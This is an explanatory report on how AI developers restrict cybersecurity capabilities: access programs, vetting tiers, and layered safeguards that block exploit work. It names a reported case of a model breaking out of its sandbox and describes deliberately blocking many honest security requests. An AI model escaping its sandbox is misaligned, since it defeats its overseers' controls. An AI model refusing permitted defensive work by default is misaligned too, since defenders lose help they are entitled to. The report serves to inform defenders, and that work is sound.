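# AI security products for organizations outside restricted access programs

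## Why some AI security capabilities are restricted

AI security products use large language models to find weaknesses in software and help people repair them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the models behind Claude and ChatGPT respectively, both sell such products to ordinary customers but restrict some capabilities. Since April 2026, Anthropic has limited its models with the strongest hacking skills to organizations it approves. Since February 2026, OpenAI has vetted security workers and loosened the limits on its models for those who pass.

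Any paying customer can use a generally available model, but the developer's standard safeguards (trained refusals, automatic filters and account monitoring) limit what it will do. Only customers approved by the developer may use a restricted model directly. In a restricted access program, a developer vets applicants and gives the successful ones a restricted model, fewer refusals, or both. Most organizations are not in such a program. What they can buy depends on which capabilities developers chose to restrict, and developers considered how a software flaw leads to a break-in when making that choice.

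### From flaw to break-in

Suppose a storage rental firm lets customers look up their contracts online. A customer logs in and enters contract number 4071, and the server returns the contract with the customer's name, address and door code. The server checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the contract belongs to them, so any customer can enter 4072 and read somebody else's record.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses the flaw to break in or cause harm. Here, a ten-line script that logs in once, tries every contract number and saves what comes back would be enough. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, in this case one added condition that checks whether the person logged in owns the contract.

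Older testing tools, which feed a program random input and wait for a crash, tend to miss flaws like this one because the server does exactly what the programmer wrote and never crashes. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) call such flaws logic bugs, meaning gaps between what code does and what its security rules require. They reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the company's first restricted model, could reliably distinguish between the two, and that it had found web applications in which a stranger could log in without a password or become an administrator.

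An AI model that reads code well can help both a company securing its software and an attacker trying to break in. Such capabilities are called dual-use, and the wording of a request seldom shows which of them sent it. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example “find vulnerabilities in my code”, which may come from a programmer who plans to patch the code or from someone who has obtained another firm's code and wants to break into its systems.

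Once the flaw is found, the firm can write its patch as soon as it knows which check is missing, but the thief still has to build the script. In the storage case that takes minutes, so a model that refused to write it would protect hardly anyone. Exploiting a flaw in a browser or an operating system takes much more work. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) distinguishes a proof of concept, which shows only that an attacker can reach or trigger a flaw, from an exploit that does damage. To get from the first to the second, the attacker has to turn a crash into a foothold, such as the power to write to memory that should be off limits, and then combine several footholds to get past modern software's defenses. Few people can do this, which has presumably protected many organizations that were slow to install patches.

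According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview drastically reduced the work of turning software flaws into working exploits. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model produced exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks, and that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but hardly ever turned them into exploits. It produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox flaws, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Cheng and colleagues wrote that this ability to build complete attacks had concerned them most in internal testing.

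Letting everyone search for flaws but nobody prove that a flaw is exploitable would hurt defenders, who need that proof too. A security team with hundreds of reported flaws and a few programmers has to triage them, discarding the false reports and ranking the rest, and the surest way to rank a flaw is to try to exploit it. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that looked harmless in the source code because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. In fact, the protection did not apply there, and a stranger on the internet could take over the machine. This became clear only when the model attempted the attack. A team that could not attempt it would have put this flaw near the bottom of its list.

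Patches are dual-use as well. When a software maker publishes one, anybody can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues think patched flaws are in some ways more dangerous than undiscovered ones, because organizations that haven't installed the patch are protected only by the time an attacker needs to write the exploit. The danger to the storage firm ends when it updates its own server, but flaws in software that runs on millions of machines stay dangerous much longer, and organizations without technical staff are usually among the last to update.

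### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a program to find and fix flaws in the software that most other systems depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also joined, and Anthropic later put the total at roughly 50. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

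Anthropic said it restricted the model because other developers' models would soon have the same skills, and some of those developers might not release them carefully. It wanted to give the maintainers of the most important software a head start on repairs. It also lacked safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test new ones on a less capable public model first.

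According to Carlini and colleagues, the company did not train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and unsupervised work that also made the model better at patching. If that is right, the company could not simply have left the skill out, and any developer whose models keep improving at programming will face the same choice about whether to restrict access.

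Anthropic itself supplied most of the evidence behind its April decision to restrict Mythos Preview. More than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so it could not responsibly publish the details. Outsiders had only a handful of worked examples and a set of cryptographic hashes that would later prove the withheld reports had existed. Some independent support followed within weeks, when two academic benchmarks of exploit-writing, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, ranked Mythos Preview ahead of every other model tested, though Anthropic's staff had run the Mythos trials themselves. At least one independent observer, Willison (2026), supported the restriction on the first day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

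On 2 June 2026, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, many in fields the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose members for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model. Justin Beals, founder of the security startup Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that the approved organizations would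 become high-value targets and that Anthropic should check their compliance continuously.

The criterion is how many people depend on a piece of code, not how exposed an organization is or how few staff it has. There is a decent argument for this. When Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected from it, and no other way of allocating 200 places would protect as many people. But the argument covers only software that many people share. The storage firm wrote its own web form and nobody else runs it, so no member of Project Glasswing has any reason to look at it.

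### OpenAI's parallel program

Two months earlier, on 5 February 2026, OpenAI had opened a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The model was for general use, but safety training made it refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and automatic monitors flagged suspicious activity. Individuals whose honest work ran into these limits could verify their identity to face fewer of them. Research teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only level.

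A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), opened its trusted access program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse less. The company argued that risk depends on who is using a model and for what, as well as on the model, and that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. But it at first limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to a small set of vetted vendors, organizations and researchers. OpenAI's program was still at least ten times as large as Glasswing, and individual researchers could apply from the beginning.

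### Who was left outside

Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced security capabilities. Project Glasswing had about 200 members at the time, at most one for every thousand in that estimate. Most companies, including most software companies, were not members.

CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco had Anthropic's Mythos Preview from the first day, but most security vendors did not. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months in which organizations privately lobbied Anthropic for the model, while vendors, researchers and infrastructure operators rushed to get the newest models into their products. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that too many defenders still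 lacked access.

Almost all small organizations were outside the restricted access programs, and many could have done little with access. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) lists small dentist's offices, food banks, volunteer fire departments, public schools and rural water utilities, which often have neither the budget nor the staff to install routine updates on time. Semafor's *Anthropic's Mythos won't solve the cybersecurity crisis* (2026) makes the broader claim that hackers often hurt small business owners and individuals most, but gives no figures.

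Organizations outside restricted access programs benefit when the makers of their software are members, but this protection is incomplete. Cleaveland recounts a May 2026 ransomware attack on Canvas, a teaching platform, that disrupted classes for 30 million users at more than 8,000 schools and colleges. No school could have repaired Canvas by itself. Canvas's 30 million users are also well below the 100 million people that Anthropic estimated for most Glasswing members, though Anthropic did not present that figure as a cut-off.

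### Restricting a model and restricting its use

Anthropic restricted the entire Mythos Preview model, so outsiders could not use it for any purpose. Willison pointed out that Mythos was a general-purpose model much like Claude Opus 4.6, so the decision also shut out people who wanted it for accounting software or translation.

OpenAI mostly restricted what users were permitted to do with its models, while the underlying ability stayed the same across access levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* (May 2026) reports that OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as no smarter than the ordinary GPT-5.5, only less restricted on security topics. When asked for a working exploit for a known vulnerability, the public version refused. At the middle access level, for vetted defenders, the model wrote and documented the exploit. In a demonstration, GPT-5.5-Cyber also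 ran the attack against a test server and took it over.

Anthropic also restricted use. By May 2026 it was already blocking suspect security requests on its public models, with fewer blocks for vetted defenders. On 9 June it extended this method to a much more capable model, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public alongside Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. Fable 5 belonged to the Mythos class, but Anthropic blocked some high-risk security requests and routed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) later described Fable 5 as a way to make the model broadly available while blocking dual-use security work. The timing is a little odd, because only a week earlier the company had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release. It probably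 made the safeguards stronger by accepting that they would block more legitimate requests. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be routed away as well.

The two restrictions affect customers differently. Outsiders cannot use a restricted model at all. Under a restriction on use, customers have a strong model that will review code but may refuse to help prove that a flaw is real. For about six months, Anthropic ran a separate program for each restriction. Glasswing provided access to the restricted model, while the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted users fewer refusals on public models. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged them into a single program with three access tiers, and small firms and individual researchers may now apply to the lowest (*Expanding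 the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

A developer can also let more customers use a restricted model by limiting what they can do with it. Since 21 August 2026, Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, has been able to use Mythos 5 to scan code for Enterprise plan customers who have no direct access to the model. These customers choose the code to scan and receive findings and suggested patches, but they cannot give Mythos 5 any other instructions.

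## How developers sort customers into access tiers

Customers who want to direct a restricted model themselves, or want a public model to refuse them less often, have to apply to its developer. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran a program that took such applications. All three check the applicant's identity and account security, but differ on what qualifies a customer for a higher tier and what an approved customer gets.

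### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic gives approved customers in all three of its tiers the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 and the public Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tiers differ in how much security work the safeguards allow. Since the October merger with Project Glasswing, even a freelance researcher on an ordinary paid plan can apply for a Mythos model.

Much of the sorting depends on whether a customer attacks systems as part of the job. A penetration test is an attack on a system with its owner's permission, and a red team is a group that carries out such attacks to test an organization's defenses. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set these conditions:

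| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, imitating known attackers, developing attack tools and exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
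| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Plans | Pro, Max, Ultra, Team, Enterprise, API | Enterprise, API | Enterprise, API |
| User limit | None by default; an individual's approval covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification; a description of the security work | The same, plus proof of a working red team or of a testing firm's record | Verification, proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
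| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant multi-factor login, weekly key replacement, company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are running late because of high demand | None; slower than Red Team Access |

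An API key is a password that a program uses to call the model, and anyone who copies a long-lived key can use the model as its owner. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic bans static and long-lived keys in Defense Access and requires phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware key, which a fake website cannot capture. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a credential that soon expires. A company that built an automated code check around a stored key must change how that check logs in, while a researcher who only types questions into Claude has no key to replace.

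Anthropic relies partly on applicants' own attestations that they have these controls, but its developer console enforces some of the rules. Until 15 December, the console accepts for Defense Access only keys that expire within seven days, and for the two higher tiers an administrator has to switch keys off altogether.

Anthropic asks Red Team Access applicants for evidence it can verify independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a certificate issuer's page, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A company with its own red team must prove that it runs a security program. It can use a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report (both based on outside security audits), the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or a bug bounty program that has paid outsiders for reported flaws for at least 12 months. It must also name the team's lead, give the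 approximate headcount, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show the team's skill through certificates, published work or a redacted report.

Anthropic's Specialized Access tier is for those who attack systems such as power grids to test them, so running a grid does not qualify an operator. Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, but members of Project Glasswing move into the tier without a new review for current models.

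According to an October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company may reject an applicant if the applicant's main business lies outside defense, if Anthropic cannot confirm its identity, or if a government might be able to force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mostly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, and one that requests too high a tier receives any lower tier it qualifies for while the review continues. Approved customers may not use the models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops responding) or the mass destruction of data. By default, they must also let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse.

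### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber now operates under the name Daybreak. On 10 August 2026 the company divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommended Blue as the starting point for most of them and reserved Red for security testing with specially trained models. In November the company added a further approval, inside Red, for its newest security model. By 30 November 2026 the levels stood as follows:

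| | Standard use | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Secure code review, threat modeling, patching, general defense | Triage, secure code review, malware analysis, writing detection rules, incident response, checking patches | Advanced authorized security testing and controlled vulnerability research | Finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities |
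| Who can get it | Any customer | Adults applying alone; organizations | Organizations; a few individuals by exception | Red organizations that OpenAI approves for this model |
| Vetting | No application | Identity check for individuals; business verification and an eligibility review for organizations | A separate eligibility decision | A separate model approval |
| Extra security rules | None | For individuals, stricter account settings and a physical security key | Single sign-on | Single sign-on; by default, API requests only from registered network addresses |

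Which models refuse less depends on the tier, and newer models generally demand a higher one. OpenAI lists them this way:

| Model | Standard use | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also holds Red | Fewer refusals |
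| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, for customers approved earlier |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A Blue customer without Red approval therefore has to choose between a newer model and a more permissive one. In mid-November OpenAI said it was working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue customers, but two weeks later it still required Red approval for that access. Anthropic's lowest tier includes its strongest models but permits a narrower range of uses.

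The two entry tiers also differ on the task that matters most for triage, which is testing whether a newly discovered vulnerability can be exploited. Anthropic's researchers learned that the FreeBSD flaw was serious through this kind of testing. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that Blue did not support it. OpenAI assigned that work to Red. Anthropic includes vulnerability validation in Defense Access but warns that its filters may still block permitted work.

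Organizations apply to Daybreak through an intake form. Persona, an identity-verification company, then checks the business, and OpenAI decides which tier it qualifies for. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* gives no target time for this review. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator must switch Daybreak on for chosen users or projects, and people who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, through ChatGPT must then turn on a toggle. OpenAI suggests testing the setup by asking the model for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, on the customer's own machine. If the setup is wrong, the model may offer a tool that checks for the flaw instead.

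Individuals need a paid plan, a setting called Advanced Account Security, an identity check and at least one physical FIDO2 key, a small device that stores a login credential and prevents it from being copied. A passkey stored on a phone does not count. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to comply. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and customer support cannot overturn a verification decision.

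OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the model of that name, which required separate approval, on 5 November 2026 and described it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, citing Channel NewsAsia, reported that OpenAI planned to open the model to every approved Red customer over the coming weeks. OpenAI still required separate approval at the end of November.

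### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its program on 2 September 2026 with a single level. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, counted more than 650 partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* listed the following terms in late November, apart from the priority groups, which come from Flynn's announcement:

| | Fairwind Program |
|---|---|
| Priority groups | Governments and national cyber authorities; operators of critical infrastructure; makers of widely used software platforms |
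| Model | Gemini for cyber, which some partners can also use inside CodeMender, Google's agent for repairing code |
| Permitted dual-use work | Authorized threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defense or academic research |
| Users | Internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams; the organization must track their access and use |
| Security controls | Individual logins, phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, access controls |
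| Vetting | Background checks on the organization's security history and ethical record |
| Application | Through the customer's Google Cloud account team, with no fixed review time |

Google first considers how much society depends on the applicant. It publishes no application form for individuals, and a company that does not yet use Google Cloud has no account team to contact. Flynn directs everyone else to CodeMender with public models, which is available to any Google Cloud customer.

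### A twelve-person software firm

A twelve-person company that sells its own appointment-booking software and uses Claude on a Team plan, for example, can get Defense Access if its application passes. An account owner submits one application for the whole company, with its legal name, address and registration number, a description of its security work, and the attestation about logins and keys. A firm without a security team may find the description the hardest part, though Anthropic also accepts employees outside a security team who regularly do security work.

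If Anthropic approves the application, all twelve people get access, because Team plans cannot limit it to certain users. From 15 December everyone, including staff who don't program, will presumably need a phishing-resistant login. The programmers can then use Mythos on their own booking software to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. But if the software sends customers' questions to Claude, that traffic needs a separate account without the extra access.

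The firm does not qualify for Red Team Access because it has no red team to document. It would also have to move to an Enterprise or API account. Anthropic tells companies that rely on outside testers to let the testing company apply.

The firm can apply to OpenAI as an organization and would realistically get Blue access. Its programmers could also apply individually, but they would need a hardware key even if they belong to a ChatGPT Business workspace. They can't apply individually if the company has claimed its web domain with OpenAI, because OpenAI does not offer Advanced Account Security on accounts under a claimed domain. Once approved, the firm gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol.

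A company like this one is not in Google's priority groups, but it can still use CodeMender with public models if it has a Google Cloud account.

### A three-person testing firm

Anthropic's usual route for testing firms requires one of four proofs in the firm's own name: a testing accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident response teams (FIRST), authority to issue entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities (CVE), or a recent credit in that catalog for finding one. A three-person firm that tests local businesses' websites and has no accreditation could meet this requirement by reporting a new flaw in somebody else's software and having the CVE entry name the company.

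Without any of these, the firm can use a separate route for smaller testers. It must have been registered for at least one year and have public information about its services. At least two of its testers, which is two thirds of the staff at a three-person firm, must hold offensive security certificates such as OSCP. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months. It must apply from an Enterprise or API account and attest to the full list of Red Team controls, including background checks and company-controlled devices. A firm that meets these requirements can qualify without accreditation, though Anthropic does not promise approval. If only one tester holds a certificate, the firm will probably be placed in Defense Access.

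Red Team Access covers the firm's own systems and its independent bug bounty research. Paid client work, such as testing a client's website, needs a second approval, which Anthropic aims to give in about a week. The firm can apply for it only after joining a tier, so Anthropic's targets for the two approvals add up to about three weeks, and Red Team reviews are already running late.

The same firm could not use OpenAI's Daybreak for its main business. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal security work and expressly excludes security services that a company offers to others, so the firm could test its own server and little else. Red is open to organizations, and the published rules do not exclude one with three employees. OpenAI also lets approved users test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission, which sounds like penetration testing, but the exclusion of services for others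 still applies.

Its remaining option is to become an OpenAI partner. OpenAI foresees partners whose trained staff operate the model for customers, but *Become a Daybreak partner* is a form for registering interest in a future phase and does not guarantee participation or access. Google's program looks no more promising, because the firm would have to become a Google Cloud customer and then persuade an account team to admit a business outside the priority groups.

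Approving one testing firm could benefit dozens of clients that have no security staff. But the testing firm faces more obstacles than the software firm because it needs a model that will attack systems it doesn't own, which is the work developers find hardest to distinguish from crime.

### Importance, maturity and security

In 2025, policy researchers proposed a general method for such decisions, called differential access. A developer first assesses how dangerous a model's hacking skills are and decides what it wants defenders to achieve. It then rates each defender's criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much other organizations or essential services depend on the defender. Maturity covers the defender's security and regulatory record and its ability to use the tool. A model with weak hacking skills goes to everybody, a stronger one to defenders with moderate or high ratings, and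 the strongest to a select few. Every recipient of advanced capabilities should meet a baseline that includes reasonable security, no history of malicious behavior, and a record of resolving incidents.

The proposal gives priority to organizations that are both critical and mature, such as the makers of operating systems, and to critical ones with little capacity, such as many energy companies. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters come next because they find flaws that affect many others, but they would be among the first to lose access if a model's capabilities increased sharply. Small businesses rank lowest on both criticality and maturity, and they get no access in the proposal's example of a potentially high-risk model.

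Project Glasswing followed this order closely. The proposal's examples of critical and mature defenders include Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco. All six were among Anthropic's launch partners in April 2026, with Linux represented by the Linux Foundation. Google's three priority groups are also close to the proposal. OpenAI lists an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem as one of several factors it considers, but does not rank applicants by it.

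Since October, Anthropic has sorted customers mainly by task. An open-source maintainer and a water utility can both apply for Defense Access, and the utility doesn't qualify for a higher tier just because people depend on it. Specialized Access also depends on the importance of the system being tested, so a small team authorized to test a power grid has a stronger claim than the company that runs it. Sorting by task makes sense if misuse is the main danger, because permission to build exploits raises the risk more than permission to analyze malware, whoever holds it.

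Anthropic also applies only part of the maturity test. It checks logins, keys and, for Red Team Access, skill at attacking, but does not ask applicants to show that they can fix what they find. This admits small firms that the proposal would have excluded. Some of them will probably find more problems than they can fix, which is a nuisance for them but poses little danger to others.

OpenAI's treatment of individuals comes closer to the 2025 advice. Most individuals cannot get access above Blue, and Blue alone does not reduce refusals on the GPT-6.2 models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reported that some security researchers say these limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint has some merit, because limits on approved defenders do not restrict attackers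 who never apply for access.

In all three programs, the developer makes the decision, with the US government involved at Anthropic's top tier. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would instead have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and the evidence required for each. They have not tested this proposal. It would give rejected applicants a public standard to cite, but the independent bodies would struggle to keep up with rules that Anthropic and OpenAI rewrite within weeks.

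### Should the most important defenders come first?

The argument for ranking customers by importance is that fixing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who relies on it. The objection is that this ranking gives the most help to organizations that need it least, since many attackers target whoever is easiest to break into. Apple and Microsoft already have large security teams and strong reasons to buy the best tools, while a school district may have one overworked technician.

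Both sides can be right, because the value of admitting a defender depends on how much harm a break-in would cause and how much access lowers its probability. In an invented example, a break-in at a cloud provider would cost $10 billion, and access cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, which saves an average of $10 million a year. A break-in at a clinic would cost $1 million, and access cuts the yearly risk from 10 percent to 5 percent, which saves an average of $50,000 a year. The clinic's risk falls much more, but admitting the provider saves as much as admitting 200 such clinics.

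A developer that can admit only about 50 organizations, as Anthropic did in April, should start with the providers. The ranking matters less for a tier with no default user limit and a two-day review target, because the developer can admit everyone who passes an identity check. It still makes sense when a developer wants to give providers a head start on fixing flaws in shared software before similar models spread.

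The example also assumes that the clinic can use what it gets. If it has nobody to run the model or install the fixes, its risk stays at 10 percent and access saves nothing. The benefit also depends on how weak organizations get broken into.

Some organizations are breached through software they share with others, as thousands of schools were in the Canvas attack. Ranking customers by importance still works in these cases if the supplier counts as important enough to be admitted. But weaker organizations benefit late, because attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw and exploit it until the slowest organizations install the patch.

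Other attacks succeed because someone set up a system badly. The attackers who shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel line, in 2021 got in through a remote login that lacked multi-factor authentication. The 2025 proposal reviews five attacks or campaigns against critical infrastructure and finds that bad configuration was the main cause of three and the larger part of the cause in the other two. All five predate models like Mythos, so they cannot show what attackers will do now, but they suggest that a model that finds flaws in code would have missed much of the problem. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication before it grants anyone access, and that requirement would have helped Colonial more than the model itself.

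The objection is strongest for organizations with flaws in code they wrote themselves, such as the storage rental firm. Defense Access is now open to such a firm if it has someone who can describe its security work and understand the results.

For the remaining organizations, help matters more than admission to a program. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidized access but does not guarantee funding or access to a model. According to Flynn, Google has put $36 million into 35 clinics that give free, hands-on security support to more than 1,250 American hospitals, public school districts and municipal utilities, which comes to less than $29,000 per organization.

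## What a public model will and will not do in security work

A customer without vetted access can still buy a very capable model. Since 9 November 2026 the strongest public Claude model has been Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2, but with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. The safeguards therefore limit this customer's security work more than the model's skill does.

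### Three layers of safeguards

First, the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. The model writes these refusals as it writes any other answer, so it can explain the problem and offer a safer alternative.

The second layer is a set of automatic filters that Anthropic calls classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that run during a conversation and detect when a user requests a potentially harmful security task or the model produces harmful output. A classifier then stops the answer, whatever the model would have written. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memory, so an office manager could set one off by asking Claude to summarize a folder that contains an old penetration test report.

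The third layer is account monitoring, in which Anthropic analyzes past traffic for patterns of misuse. This comes too late to stop a single bad answer, but it can expose an attack spread over many ordinary-looking requests.

Anthropic combines the layers because each makes mistakes. Customers can find the first two hard to tell apart, because a program that calls Claude through the API receives the same refusal signal in both cases. If a classifier was responsible, Anthropic adds a field that names it.

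### Prohibited uses and dual-use work

After Fable 5 returned to sale on 1 July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers use to sort security requests. One category, prohibited uses, includes ransomware, other malware, denial-of-service attacks, hidden channels for controlling hacked machines, and moving stolen data out of a network. Anthropic prohibits these uses because they help attackers far more than defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, such as evading antivirus software during a test, but blocks them because real attackers use them so often.

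High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing, bug bounty hunting, writing exploits, and testing industrial control systems or payment networks. Security professionals do these things every day, but a filter cannot check whether a user has permission, so Anthropic blocks this work on public models and lifts the block for approved customers.

In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* told applicants that approval would not unlock prohibited uses. The rules have probably changed since then. On 2 December, Anthropic gave a shorter list of activities that it bans in every access tier. The list still includes extortion, denial of service, mass destruction and physical damage. It also includes election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent, but not malware. The list only gives examples, so it is unclear whether an approved red team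 may now write malware. But Anthropic lets such teams imitate known attackers and build attack tools, which would be difficult under the July rules.

The two remaining categories are low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly reachable systems, and benign work, such as writing secure code, fixing known flaws, configuring firewalls and analyzing logs. Anthropic does not aim to block benign work. It allows many low-risk dual-use requests but deliberately blocks a large fraction of them, a practice it calls the safety margin. The classifiers stop requests that are probably harmless because a stricter setting lets fewer harmful ones through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

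A wide margin blocks many honest requests, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 10,000 security requests arrive and ten come from attackers. A loose setting blocks nine of the ten along with 90 honest requests, while a strict setting blocks all ten along with 900 honest requests. Because so few requests come from attackers, most of the blocked requests are honest even at the loose setting.

Anthropic has narrowed its blocks on finding vulnerabilities. In July it tried to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find, since those would help attackers most. With Fable 5.1, the strongest public Claude model, it began to allow searches for flaws in source code at every access level, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September. Anyone may use the model to look for flaws in their own code, and the main restriction is now on proving that a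 flaw can be exploited.

### When a filter fires on Claude Fable

If a classifier blocks a security request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude reruns the request on the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* (October 2026). The user sees a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the filter may fire again because the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8 for security requests.

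A program that uses the API gets no automatic second attempt after a refusal unless its programmer has configured one. Without that, an overnight Fable code review could leave some files unchecked, and the firm would notice only if its program recorded the refusals.

Anthropic does not charge for a security request that it blocks before the answer begins. If the filter stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the request and the text produced so far. Anthropic charges separately for the Opus answer, at Opus prices.

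Opus 4.8, the older model, has safeguards too. Suppose a programmer at the storage rental firm gives Fable the code that shows customers their contracts. The model may find the missing ownership check and write the patch. If the programmer then asks for a script that tries every contract number, to see how many records a thief could have copied, the request counts as exploit development. Fable's filter will probably block it, and Opus 4.8 will probably refuse it, because in July Anthropic was blocking exploit work by default on its Opus models. The refusal matters little here because the script is only ten lines long, but it matters much more when a flaw takes an expert to exploit.

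### Which defensive tasks go through

The table sorts common tasks by Anthropic's statements between July and December 2026.

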